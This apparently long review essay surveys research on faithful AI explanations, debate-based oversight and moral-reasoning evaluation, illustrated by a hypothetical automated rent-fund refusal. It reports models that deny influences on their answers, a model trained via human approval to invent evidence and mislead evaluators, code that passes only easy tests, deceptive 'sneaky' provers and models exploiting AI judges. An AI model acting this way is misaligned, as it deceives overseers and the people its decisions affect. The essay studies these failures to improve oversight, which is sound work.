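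On new examples with inserted words, the yes-or-no training brought Llama 3.1 8B to 0.537 and Qwen3-8B to 0.552. But these models did not mention the influence in their explanations, and often wrote that the word had made no difference. Training the explanations directly was better at getting them to reflect the influence, with correlations of 0.536 and 0.404. The researchers also tested hints about a user's opinion, but those figures need caution because the scores printed for both kinds of training are identical.

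The models that learned to write better explanations also wrote better ones for question sets left out of training. Transfer from one kind of cue to another was much weaker. Llama models trained on inserted words did slightly better on user opinions, with a correlation of 0.178, but Qwen did not, and neither improved on inserted words after training on user opinions. Cheah and colleagues identified only once, before training, which words changed each model's answers. Training then altered the models, so some of those labels may have gone out of date. The researchers acknowledge that part of the gain may have come from the models' decisions drifting towards the old labels.

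In 2025, OpenAI separated the report from the task with what it calls confessions. According to *Split Personality Training* (2026), the model answers and then writes a separate confession, and the reward for honesty in the confession doesn't depend on how well the model did the task. The confessions rarely missed misbehaviour. The separation is sensible, because if one score covered both the task and the confession, a model that had broken a rule could lower its score by admitting it. But training for confessions still changes the network that does the task, which could make it worse at the task. *Split Personality Training* instead trains honest reporting into a small set of extra parameters that developers switch off while the model does its main work.

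The city could ask its system for a confession after each decision, but the reward would be only as accurate as the city's evidence about what happened. A confession that went only to officials would also help an auditor more than it helped Dana.

### Faithfulness as consistency

Whether Dana's letter is faithful depends on what the system does in other cases. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many other faults in language models show up only when we compare several outputs. They argue that developers should train directly for self-consistency instead of scoring each output separately.

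Their proposal starts with two related inputs, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and the model's outputs, *y*₁ and *y*₂. A function φ(*x*₁, *y*₁, *x*₂, *y*₂) gives 0 if the outputs fit together and −1 if they don't. One way to use it is to have training maximise

ordinary score + λ × average of φ

where λ sets how much consistency matters. In the rent fund case, *x*₁ could be Dana's file and *x*₂ the same file without her earlier applications. If her letter cites only her income but the decision changes when the earlier applications disappear, φ is −1.

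The contractor could remove this inconsistency by making the letters match the decisions, which Pres and colleagues call self-description, or by making the decisions match the letters, which they call self-alignment. If the income limit is fair, the city should prefer self-alignment, because the system would then refuse people for the reason the council approved. Cheah's experiment may have produced some self-alignment by accident, but a city should do it deliberately, after checking that the stated reason is a good one.

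A consistency score is easier to compute because it often needs no outside record of right answers, but a bad system can score perfectly. For example, a system that refused everybody and always wrote that the fund could not help would never contradict itself. Pres and colleagues accept this objection and recommend combining the consistency score with ordinary rewards for useful answers. They also accept that enforcing consistency may make a model worse at tasks that need flexibility, and they cite an experiment in which consistency training made models built for the purpose more likely to agree with whatever users believed.

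### Accuracy and approval

The main objection to training a model's stated reasons is that the model may learn to please whoever scores them. Šekrst writes that when training rewards reasons that satisfy human evaluators, the reasoning comes to reflect what counts as an acceptable explanation, which may be entirely different from what happened inside the model. She compares this to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended signals from its questioners. Experiments support her worry by showing that strong pressure to make reasoning look acceptable to a monitor can make it less truthful.

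This objection is decisive against rewarding approval but much weaker against rewarding accuracy. Suppose the system refused Dana because of her earlier applications and would have paid her without them. The contractor considers two possible letters. Staff rate each letter without knowing what caused the refusal, and a simulator uses each letter to predict what the system would do if her file didn't include the earlier applications.

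| | Letter citing her income | Letter citing her earlier applications |
|---|---|---|
| Staff rating | 9 out of 10 | 3 out of 10 |
| Simulator's prediction without the earlier applications | Refuse | Pay |
| What the system does without them | Pay | Pay |
| Reward for accuracy | 0 | 1 |

Staff prefer the first letter because it gives a respectable reason. If the contractor trains the system on their ratings, it will learn to cite income whatever caused the refusal, and better writing would make the problem worse. Under the accuracy reward, the income letter earns nothing, because the contractor compares the prediction with a second run of the system, and good writing doesn't change the result of that run.

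Rewarding accuracy covers only the changes that the contractor tests, so letters could become accurate about earlier applications and remain wrong about postcodes. It also depends on the simulator reading the letters sensibly. And a model can get more reward by becoming predictable, as some of Hase and Potts's models did, which need not involve better reasons.

Training for accuracy can also turn back into training for approval if developers penalise a letter for revealing a bad reason, as the contractor may be tempted to do. Turpin and colleagues suggest using such an admission to find and fix the fault in the reward. For Dana's system, that would mean correcting how it treats repeat applicants while still rewarding any letter that gives the true reason.

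### Self-knowledge or a good guess

An experienced colleague can often predict a caseworker's decision without access to her thoughts. A model that learns to report its own reasons may likewise be inferring them from what training has taught it about its usual behaviour.

Karvonen and colleagues trained models to predict whether a given edit to a request would change their own behaviour, using results from the researchers' automated investigations. The models improved a great deal, including on planted hints, which the training had not targeted. But a second model trained on the same data about the first predicted the first model's behaviour just as well. The researchers found no sign that a model had any special knowledge of itself.

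*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) gives more support to the idea that models can introspect. The researchers trained models on a decision task and also asked them to describe how they were deciding. The models came to describe their decisions accurately without being trained to do so, though much later than they learned to decide well. By one point in training, decisions scored 0.92 and the match between descriptions and behaviour had reached 0.83. The researchers found several signs that the decisions and the descriptions shared a cause inside the network. These results are compatible with those of Karvonen's group, since a model might be able to introspect on one well-practised task but not on the varied behaviour that group studied.

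The difference matters to an individual tenant. Suppose the system has learned from audits that when it refuses repeat applicants, it usually does so because they have applied before. It could give that reason in every such letter and be right nine times out of ten, but Dana may have been refused for a different reason. The letters could also become wrong without warning after the contractor updated the system.

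Volunteering a reason is harder still. Someone who asks a model whether deleting Dana's earlier applications would change the decision must already suspect that they matter. In the letter to Dana, the model has to name the factor without that help. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to write open-ended explanations. The larger model's accuracy at attributing its answers to a planted hint rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model did not improve. In more varied cases, the explanations helped weak models predict behaviour but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

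### An honest bad reason

In one of Hase and Potts's test questions, the user says she ate the last doughnut, which her husband was saving for the morning, and asks whether that was wrong. She ends by saying she thinks it was not. Before the training, gpt-oss-120b argued that taking the doughnut was a minor matter and answered no. After the training, it still answered no, but first wrote that eating the doughnut was inconsiderate and that it would answer yes if it were not adjusting its response to fit the user's perspective.

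The second account is more truthful, but the model still defers to the user. Hase and Potts intended this, since their reward does not favor reliance on any particular evidence. Similarly, in the experiment with the faulty reward, the model that mentioned its cues 94% of the time followed them to the wrong answer about as often as the other models did.

A letter that truthfully gave Dana's earlier applications as the reason would not make the refusal defensible either. But she would know what to challenge, and an official who read the letter would know what to correct without inferring it from hundreds of outcomes. The contractor would then have to stop earlier applications from affecting the decision and run the counterfactual tests again, since changing how decisions are made can make previously accurate letters wrong.

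## Does debate test a justification or reward persuasion?

Suppose the training has worked, and Dana's letter now gives the reason the system acted on: her income is over the limit. That may still be a bad reason. The council may have waived the limit for people in her position, and Dana and the official who signs the letter may not know the rules well enough to notice. Courts deal with this problem by giving each side a lawyer who gains from finding the other side's mistakes. Debate applies the same idea to AI systems. Two models argue for opposite answers before a less knowledgeable judge. Training rewards the model that convinces the judge, whether or not its justification is sound, though debate's inventors hoped that sound justifications would win.

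### How the game works

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, proposed the method while at OpenAI. In its simplest form, it works as follows:

1. Two models see the same question.
2. Each states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. A person reads the exchange and picks the winner, following an instruction such as to choose whichever model said the most useful true thing.
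5. Training makes each model more likely to win. One model's gain is always the other's loss.

The proposal rests on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. If that is true, a model that gives a false answer will usually lose to an opponent that exposes it, and training will push both models towards true answers and the strongest honest case for them. Once training is over, developers can skip the debate and use the answer.

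Suppose two models debate whether the city should have refused Dana. The model defending the refusal points out that her income is over the limit. Its opponent replies that the council waives the limit for any tenant with an eviction date, and that Dana has one. The defender answers that the waiver covers only dates set by a court, and that Dana's comes from her landlord's letter. The opponent produces a court order with the same date. The judge now only has to check whether the order is genuine, which takes one phone call. She never looked up the waiver, but she has some reason to believe it exists, because the defender would have gained by denying it and instead argued only about what it covered.

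This exchange tests whether the refusal was right, but not what the operative reason was. The two models would have produced the same arguments even if Dana's earlier applications had caused the refusal. To debate the cause, the city would have to ask a different question, such as whether the system would have paid Dana without her earlier applications, and allow counterfactual tests as evidence.

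### A judge with limited powers

Irving and colleagues compare the judge to a computer program that can do only quick calculations. Working alone, she can answer only what she can work out herself. If an expert gives her an answer with evidence, she can also settle questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, like a completed sudoku. An opponent extends her reach further. Let *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) be 1 if she sides with an expert who says *x* about question *q*, after hearing the reply *y*. The expert can be sure of winning if

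there is an *x* such that, for every *y*, *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1

Each further exchange adds a "there is" and a "for every". With enough exchanges, perfectly skilled debaters could lead this judge to the right answer on any problem in PSPACE, the large class of problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

Counting prime numbers shows how this is possible. Suppose a debater claims that there are 78,498 primes below one million. It then has to say how many lie in each half of the range. If the total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and the opponent picks that half. The debater then does the same for that half, and so on. After about 20 rounds they disagree about a single number, and the judge checks whether it is prime. She has to do only some addition and one easy test, while counting the primes herself would have taken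 years.

Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy, and it fits some disputes about Dana better than others. If the two models disagree about her yearly income, they can narrow the disagreement to one month and then to one payslip, where the judge would find the back payment. If they disagree about whether income should matter at all, they may reach a point where reasonable judges differ and no document settles the question. Irving and colleagues note that someone could easily believe debate works for telling cats from dogs in photographs but doubt that it works for complex moral questions.

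### Stories the judge has not read

The first experiments with people had failed to show that debate helped, but Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) got better results in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. Their 19 participants, including 12 undergraduates from New York University's debate team, argued over hard questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters had read the story, but they could show the judge short quotations, which the software verified as genuine. For comparison, other judges questioned a single adviser, who had to defend the wrong answer half the time, an arrangement researchers call consultancy.

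In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used similar questions with language models as debaters. The table gives the share of questions judges got right.

| | Judge alone | Single adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues, human debaters and judges | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues, GPT-4 debaters, human judges | – | 80% | 78% |
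| Khan and colleagues, model debaters, human judges | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues, model debaters and judges | 48% | 54% | 76% |

In the 2023 experiment, debate made no detectable difference when GPT-4 did the arguing. This was partly because an opponent is most useful when the other side can argue convincingly for a wrong answer, and GPT-4 did this poorly. Judges who questioned GPT-4 with no opposing debater were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and 74% when it defended the right one. Human advisers who defended the wrong answer fooled their judges 40% of the time.

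Khan and colleagues also tested whether better persuaders would mislead the judge. They had models write several arguments and keep the one that another model, which, like the judge, had not read the story, found most convincing. In debates, the judge's accuracy rose as the debaters became more persuasive, because the extra skill helped the side with the right answer more. When a single adviser became more persuasive, accuracy fell. This is the best evidence that debate can make persuasive skill help test a justification. But the result depended on the certified quotations. Khan and colleagues say that without them, a debater could invent a story in which its answer was correct, and the judge could not find out.

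Kenton, Siegel and colleagues extended the comparison to nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). Debate beat consultancy on all of them, though they admit that an adviser who is wrong half the time is easy to beat. Debate did better than letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had a text she couldn't see, but it made little or no difference on the other tasks. Judges who could read the text did better still. So an official who has time to read Dana's file should read it, and debate is worth the trouble only when the material is too long or too technical.

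Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases in which the model argued for the answer it would have chosen anyway. Judges believed a lone adviser about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. With an opponent present, judges caught many more of the wrong choices but rejected more of the right ones. A city would have to decide how many correct decisions it was willing to see overturned to catch the mistakes.

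### Judges who already have a view

Readers have no prior opinion about the plot of a science-fiction story, but an official may already be sure that repeat applicants are cheating. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested judges who already had beliefs. They wrote pairs of claims about ten unfamiliar technologies and arranged the experiments so that roughly half the judges started with a false belief. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. A single adviser made no difference. The improvement from debate is real, but 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing.

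Most model judges improved much less than the human judges. GPT-5.2 rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues also had groups of models discuss the debate before deciding. In groups made up of copies of one model, outnumbered members who started with the right answer were more likely to abandon it than those who started with the wrong answer were to correct it. The reverse was true in groups of different models.

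The weakness of model judges matters because developers would probably use models to judge most training debates, since people's time is expensive. Irving and colleagues proposed doing this with models that learn to predict a human judge's verdicts.

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper on models as legal decision-makers, points out that a good judge is sometimes persuaded to change her mind but doesn't always agree with the most convincing advocate.

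### Arguments too long to check

In the prime-counting example, the opponent always knew which half was wrong, but in practice it may not. Someone defending a false conclusion can break an easy question into so many difficult parts that an honest opponent can't find the mistake, even if both know there is one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem, and it arose unplanned in experiments that Barnes described in 2020. If the city's system refused Dana because of a hardship score built from 200 small adjustments, the opponent might be sure the score was wrong but unable to say where.

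Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) respond in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* by changing which side must find the fault. One model, the prover, breaks its argument into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each claim a probability of being true. The prover must then pick one of these probabilities and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves to that claim. If neither side can find a mistake, the estimator wins. A prover therefore gains nothing by hiding a flaw so well that it can't find the flaw itself, because it also can't show which of the estimator's probabilities are too low.

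Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can win on average against a dishonest prover without doing much more computation than the prover does. An honest prover can also win, but only if its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the parts don't greatly change the probability of the conclusion. (An earlier version of the theorem contained an error in the definition of stability, which the July 2026 revision corrects.)

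Dana's hardship score would fail this requirement if the refusal depended on every adjustment being right. Suppose the estimator is 99% sure of each one and treats possible errors as independent. The probability that all 200 are right is

0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

By contrast, suppose the city has three payslips, any one of which would prove that her income is over the limit. With the same 1% doubt about each, the probability that at least one is sound is 1 − 0.01³, or 99.9999%. The method would accept the payslips and reject the score, even if every adjustment were correct. That would be a serious loss in mathematics, where long chains of reasoning are normal, but it is closer to an advantage in a housing office, because a refusal that one small mistake in 200 would invalidate is hard to defend to the person refused.

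### Debating moral questions

Most of these experiments used questions with known answers so that the researchers could tell whether debate helped. The question of whether the income limit is fair has no such answer. Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026) observe in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* that studies of debate on ambiguous moral questions have examined debaters' beliefs and the format of the exchange, but not whether the verdicts were justifiable.

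Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment*, used 145 questions, drawn mainly from collections of moral dilemmas, that each of four models answered consistently when the wording changed. They took those answers as the models' prior beliefs. Before a debate, they described to the model a judge who was likely to disagree with it and asked which side it wanted to defend. Models often switched to the side the judge would favour, but rarely switched when they knew nothing about the judge.

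When models had to argue both sides, they won more often on the side they had favoured beforehand. Carro and colleagues take this as support for the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but the judge's own opinions are at least as likely an explanation. The judge, a smaller model, chose the same side of a dilemma in about 85% of its verdicts, whichever models were arguing, so its opinion seems to have settled most of the debates. If it shared most of the debaters' moral views, as models trained on similar text may, a model arguing for its own view would usually have been arguing for the judge's view too.

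The researchers also asked a different model to compare single arguments without knowing what their writers believed. It rated arguments as clearer and more relevant when models had written them against their own views. So the arguments that won debates were not generally the ones rated clearer and more relevant. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025), the models' assigned personas influenced both their initial positions on everyday dilemmas and the outcomes of the debates, though the reasons for and against each action were the same.

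A debate about the income limit could still be useful. An opponent could show that the council had used old rent figures, or had made exceptions for some tenants but not for similar ones, and the judge can check such claims. But when the two sides agree on the facts and disagree about how much need should count against fairness to people who applied earlier, the city mainly learns the judge's opinion from her verdict.

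### Training for agreement

All the debates described so far used models that had not been trained to win. The clearest evidence of what happens when a model learns from a judge's approval comes from training without an opponent. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained a small model to answer questions about long stories and to argue for its answers. The reward came from a second model that imitated human ratings. Afterwards, 35 people judged whether the answers were right. They could consult the story but had only three minutes for each question.

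The training made people approve the model's answers more often, but it barely improved the answers. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, evaluators accepted 41.0% of its answers before training and 65.1% after. The model had learned to invent or select evidence and to build consistent arguments for false conclusions. Results were similar when the reward came from general user preferences. In a programming experiment, another model learned to write programs that passed the simple tests people usually run but failed harder ones. Nobody had asked either model to deceive anyone. If the city's contractor rewarded letters that officials approved after reading them for three minutes, it should expect the same result.

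Recent systems are also more persuasive than almost any official. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policy issues they expected to argue best and were paid to prepare for an average of eight hours. In written conversations, they shifted people's views by 8.3 percentage points compared with a control group. AI shifted views by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. The experiment measured changes in opinion, so it doesn't show that AI can argue for false claims as well as true ones. But it suggests that a housing officer who has to resist a system's arguments will often fail.

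Defenders of debate can reply that the models in these experiments faced no opponent, and that an opposing model could easily win by exposing a fabricated quotation that a tired reader would miss. Training results partly support this. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) compared debate with ordinary training in which an AI judge supplies the reward, and found that models trained with debate exploited faults in the judge less often. But it also describes exploiting the judge as the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict what the debaters can do, and warns that results may differ on tasks involving value judgments. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites tests of four kinds of oversight game in which debate succeeded most often, but every method did worse as the supervised system grew stronger.

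Another approach is to reward arguments that a weaker reader can check. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a small verifier model to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that fooled it. They then retrained the verifier on the provers' solutions and repeated the process. The verifier became harder to fool. People with little time also became better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, although they had taken no part in the training.

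This partly answers the worry by showing that a model can learn to be convincing by being easy to check. The method works only where the trainer knows which solutions are correct, because the reward depends on correctness as well as on the verifier's acceptance. The city could use it for claims about what Dana earned and which rules apply to her, because it can collect settled cases on those questions, but not to decide whether the limit is fair. The training also made the sneaky prover better at deceiving people, who became worse at checking its solutions, so a contractor would need to be sure which of the two models it was installing.

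### Arguing to win and answering for a decision

Even a debate that always picked the right winner wouldn't give Dana what she asked for when she telephoned. Debaters address the judge, not Dana. The model defending the refusal could win by citing a bank transfer that no one had mentioned to her and that she could have explained in a sentence. Henselmans and colleagues recall Habermas's demand that a justification address the people affected and let them contest it. A debate before an official includes an opponent, but it doesn't address Dana or let her contest the refusal herself.

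Debate also discourages conceding. Under the original rules, both models may give the same answer at the start, and either may argue that nobody can know, but a model that changes its answer partway through loses. Irving and colleagues accept that this would be unnatural in a human discussion, where each side learns from the other. Most experimenters go further and assign the sides. In the 2026 experiments, Carro and colleagues made each model keep to a consistent line, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise have drifted towards agreement. But for someone who has to answer for a decision, admitting a mistake is sometimes the only good reply. Henselmans and colleagues consider it legitimate to change one's position in an ethical argument in response to a new consideration, though they add that a speaker who retreats from every claim is as useless as one who never retreats.

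A lawyer may defend a client she believes is guilty, and a model in a debate may defend an answer it would have rejected. This does little harm to the test, since the quality of an objection doesn't depend on who raises it. It would be a serious fault in the city's own reply to Dana, because the city is also using that reply to tell her why it refused her. The American official who looked for a respectable reason to ask about citizenship in the census was doing what a debater does.

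The result of a debate may not help Dana either. In training, the judge's verdict changes the network, so it may improve decisions about later applicants, but nobody reopens the case the models argued about. Once the system is in use, there may be no debates at all. Someone who answers for a decision has to be prepared to change it. The city could fix this particular problem by holding a live debate whenever a tenant appeals and committing in advance to follow the verdict.

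### Dana as the judge

If Dana judged the debate herself, the model defending the refusal would have to address her in terms she could follow. She would also have a skilled debater arguing her side, which most applicants lack. Kyle Behm's discrimination complaint depended on his father, a retired lawyer. Dana also knows things no other judge does, such as what she earned in March, so she could point out the error as soon as a model quoted the inflated payroll figure. When Khan and colleagues let human judges question the debaters, accuracy didn't improve, but those judges knew nothing about the story.

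She also wants the money. If training rewarded whichever side she and other refused tenants chose, models would learn that defending a refusal loses, even when the refusal is justified. Applicants who would get less money as a result would have no say. A contractualist would add that the test is whether she could reasonably reject the refusal, which her actual rejection doesn't settle.

The opposite danger is that a persuasive model would talk Dana out of a good complaint. She would be worried about losing her home, and perhaps judging late in the evening, while listening to a system that may argue better than a world champion. An opposing debater would help, but only if she kept listening. In the experiment by Michael and colleagues, a quarter of the debates that judges got wrong had ended after a single round, before either side could answer the other's opening case.

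The city could instead leave the verdict to people who gain nothing from it. Dana would choose which objections a model argues for her, correct the facts, and read everything both models write. Several judges would probably be better than one. In the 2026 experiments, weighted voting by groups of people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%, a larger gain than debate produced for people judging alone. Some of the judges could be former tenants who have been through an eviction, since they would know when a model was describing one badly.

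## How could a failure to justify be detected?

A debate about Dana's refusal could miss some faults in her letter, no matter who judges the debate. An auditor needs a different test for each kind of fault, because a letter can pass most of the tests and still not justify the refusal to her.

| Failure | How it could look in Dana's case | Test |
|---|---|---|
| No reason | The letter says only that the city applied its regulations | Check that the letter names a fact about her and the rule that makes it count |
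| A false premise | The letter gives an income that includes the back payment | Compare each stated fact with a source outside the system |
| A premise too weak for the conclusion | She is over the limit, but she has an eviction date and the council waives the limit for such tenants | Raise the standard objections to that kind of argument and assess the replies |
| A reason that was not operative | The letter cites her income, but her earlier applications caused the refusal | Change the stated fact, run the file again and see whether the decision changes |
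| A reason she could reasonably reject | The system refused her for applying before, and the letter admits it | Compare the strongest objection to this rule with the strongest objection to each alternative |
| A decision that does not move | She proves that her income is under the limit, and the system apologises and refuses her again | Correct a fact in a live exchange and see whether the decision changes as it should |

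Some of these tests take little effort. Anyone can see that a letter contains no reason, and the city can rerun a file in seconds. Checking a premise takes longer, because someone has to get Dana's payslips. The test for reasonable rejection requires the most judgment, because someone has to assess what applicants lose under each rule and how much it matters.

### Questions that come with the argument

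To find a premise that is too weak for its conclusion, an auditor has to think of good objections. The philosopher Douglas Walton and his colleagues made this easier by cataloguing common patterns of argument, with critical questions that tend to expose each pattern's weak points. *TRACE* (2026) counts about sixty patterns and compares the questions to a cross-examination prepared in advance.

Dana's letter argues from an established rule: the city refuses anyone over the limit, and she is over it. The critical questions for such an argument include whether the rule really covers the case, whether another rule overrides it and whether there are grounds for an exception. The council would defend the limit itself differently, as a way to get money to the poorest households. A critic should then ask whether the limit achieves that goal and whether another policy would too. *ELLIS Alicante at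 CQs-Gen 2025* (2025), an entry in a competition to generate critical questions, includes similar questions for arguments from good consequences, such as whether the consequences are likely and whether bad ones might outweigh them.

Henselmans and colleagues turned these questions into a test of language models, which they published in September 2026. They took 200 dilemmas from an existing collection called MoralChoice, using only ambiguous ones in which no option is clearly best, and put them to nine models. The test has four phases:

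1. The model reads a dilemma and answers in its own words. The researchers separate the reasoning it wrote before the answer from the justification in the answer itself.
2. A judge model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, identifies the main pattern of argument in each text. It chooses from 13 patterns that are common in moral discussion, with about 45 others in reserve, and rewrites the pattern's critical questions to fit the dilemma.
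3. The original model answers the questions, once to defend its reasoning and once to defend its justification.
4. Two judge models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, score each defence.

The scoring uses the philosopher Trudy Govier's criteria for a good argument. The premises must be acceptable (reasonable to believe), relevant to the conclusion, and together sufficient grounds for it. Suppose a critical question is whether Dana qualifies for an exemption. "The council allows no exemptions" is unacceptable because it is false. "She owes two months' rent" is true but irrelevant. "Few applicants qualify for one" is true and relevant, but it gives insufficient grounds for thinking that Dana doesn't.

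Each judge scores every answer 1, 2 or 3 on each criterion, then scores the whole defence in the same way. A 1 means that the defence does not meet the criterion, and a single 1 makes the defence a failure. The judges also score whether the model kept a stable position, but this score does not count towards failure.

The judges agreed on whether a defence had failed in 89.6% of 3,389 cases, and people settled the other 352. Much of this agreement could be due to chance, because failures were fairly rare. Two judges who each failed 18% of the defences at random would agree about 70% of the time. The judges disagreed on about 30% of the defences by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3, but on fewer than 5% of those by any other model.

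Of the 6,778 sets of scores, 18.2% included a failure.

| Model | Average score (0 to 1) | Failures | Same pattern of argument in reasoning and answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | 1.0% | – |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 3.3% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 4.3% | 78.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 10.3% | 79.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 11.3% | 77.0% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.74 | 12.8% | 66.5% |
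| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 50.6% | 58.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 54.8% | 62.5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 produced 67.8% of the failures. Yet Claude had the same average score as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which rarely failed. Claude's answers were nearly always acceptable and relevant, but about half the time the judges thought its defence as a whole did not adequately address the questions. The ranking of models therefore depends heavily on whether we count failures or average scores.

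Across the eight models whose reasoning the researchers could read, defences of the reasoning scored higher than defences of the polished answer that followed it, though we might expect the reverse. This held on every criterion except the relevance of individual answers, where almost every defence got close to full marks. The differences were small, between 0.017 and 0.037 on a scale from 0 to 1.

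The design may explain part of this gap. Models could see both their reasoning and their answer when defending the reasoning, but only the answer when defending the answer. The reasoning was also longer than the answer in most models, although models with relatively longer reasoning did not have a larger advantage. Henselmans and colleagues suspect that models leave out risks and trade-offs when they write for a reader. If they are right, Dana's letter will usually be weaker than the reasoning on the city's server.

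For every model, the pattern of argument also changed between the reasoning and the answer in at least a fifth of the dilemmas. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the answers, while arguments that weigh actions against values were less common in the answers. An official who read only the letters could therefore overestimate how much the system reasoned about consequences. A single model classified all the arguments, so some of the mismatches may come from inconsistent classification, though random errors would not explain a shift towards consequences. We also can't tell from a mismatch which of the two texts, if either, reports the operative reason.

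### When an honest answer loses marks

Suppose the system has defended Dana's refusal by citing her income, and a judge then asks about exemptions. If the system can't see court records, it should reply that the refusal is right unless she has an eviction date. This answer is better than insisting on the refusal, but it could score worse because it narrows the original claim and leaves the conclusion with less support. The scoring can't distinguish a justified qualification from an evasive one. Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing them would require a view about the right answer, and they designed their method to work without one.

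The models seem to have lost many marks for qualifying their claims. Defences that scored badly on "sufficient grounds" were about as long as those that scored well, but they used words like "might" and "perhaps" about 50% more often than the rest. The judges recorded a contradiction or an abandoned argument in only 2.1% of cases. The researchers interpret most of the hedging as evasion, because it appeared after the questions and usually came without a retraction. This is plausible, but people also qualify their claims when someone points out a real difficulty. A search for phrases like "you're right" could not show which explanation was correct, because 96.7% of the defences contained none.

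Models also did nearly all the judging. Claude Sonnet 4.6 selected the questions, scored the answers and was one of the models tested. However, when GPT-5.4 judged Claude's defences, it failed them on sufficiency at about the same rate as Claude did. GPT-5.4 returned its own reasoning in encrypted form, so the researchers could test only its answers. For Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro, they had summaries of the reasoning, which may not match the reasoning itself.

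Another limit, which matters more for Dana, is that nobody in these exchanges had anything to lose, so nobody could supply a missing fact, accept a concession or complain that the reply had missed the point.

### Moral reasoning or a good copy

A model could answer every critical question well and still have reached its decision on other grounds. Julia Haas and colleagues discuss this difficulty in a 2026 *Nature* article, where they distinguish moral performance, producing appropriate outputs, from moral competence, producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations. As Henselmans and colleagues explain the "facsimile problem", nothing in a language model's design guarantees that the process behind a moral answer resembles the reasoning the answer seems to express. The model may have seen the standard dilemmas in training, with plenty of commentary, and may be reproducing what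 people usually say about them.

UAB Reporter (2026), which interviewed co-author Joshua May, describes the article's proposed remedies. Testers should write questions that models have not seen before and cannot answer by guessing what the questioner wants to hear. They should also vary both details that matter, such as whether a lie to your wife is part of planning her surprise party, and details that don't, such as whether you tell it on a Monday or a Tuesday. They should vary the format too, since in one experiment models gave opposite answers to identical questions when they had to reply briefly in their own words instead of choosing from a list.

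Henselmans and colleagues argue that their results count against the strong form of the worry, which predicts that a mere copy of moral reasoning will collapse when someone challenges its steps. Most of the models held up well. But models can learn to write good replies to objections just as they learn to write good arguments. The questions also came after the verdict, so a capable system could refuse Dana because of her postcode and then defend the income limit against every question. Separate work by the same researchers supports this caution, finding that the same models failed tests of coherence when they had to reach moral verdicts as agents.

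### Grading the reasoning

*Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveyed 69 evaluations of models' moral abilities from 2020 to 2025. All but one assessed the models' verdicts, and 52 compared them with a reference answer. In 33, the researchers also asked for justifications, but none investigated whether the verdicts were actually based on those justifications.

Snoswell and colleagues think reference answers are the wrong standard for most hard moral questions, because reasonable people disagree about the answers. They would rather test whether a model is reasonable. A reasonable agent reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, can give adequate reasons for them, treats morally similar cases consistently, and makes only reasonable mistakes.

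*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) divides moral reasoning into five skills: picking out the morally relevant features of a case, weighting them, explaining why they matter, combining them into a conclusion, and noticing what information is missing. Members of the public compared pairs of responses on each skill. On 12 published dilemmas, six models did at least as well as lay people on every measure. The researchers then wrote 12 new stories that mixed the relevant features with irrelevant detail, much as a real housing file does. On these, three of the six models did worse than lay people at picking out the relevant features.

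That weakness has largely disappeared, at least for written cases. Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026) reports a newer test with 1,000 cases, in which models identified much the same features with or without added distractions.

The largest effort to grade reasoning is *MoReBench* (2025), which pairs 1,000 scenarios with 23,018 criteria written by 53 experts in moral philosophy. Each criterion describes one thing that good reasoning about the scenario should include or avoid, and has a weight from −3 to +3. A judge model checks a response against each criterion. To check that the criteria did not favour one side, experts wrote strong arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases, and the two sets of arguments received almost the same average score.

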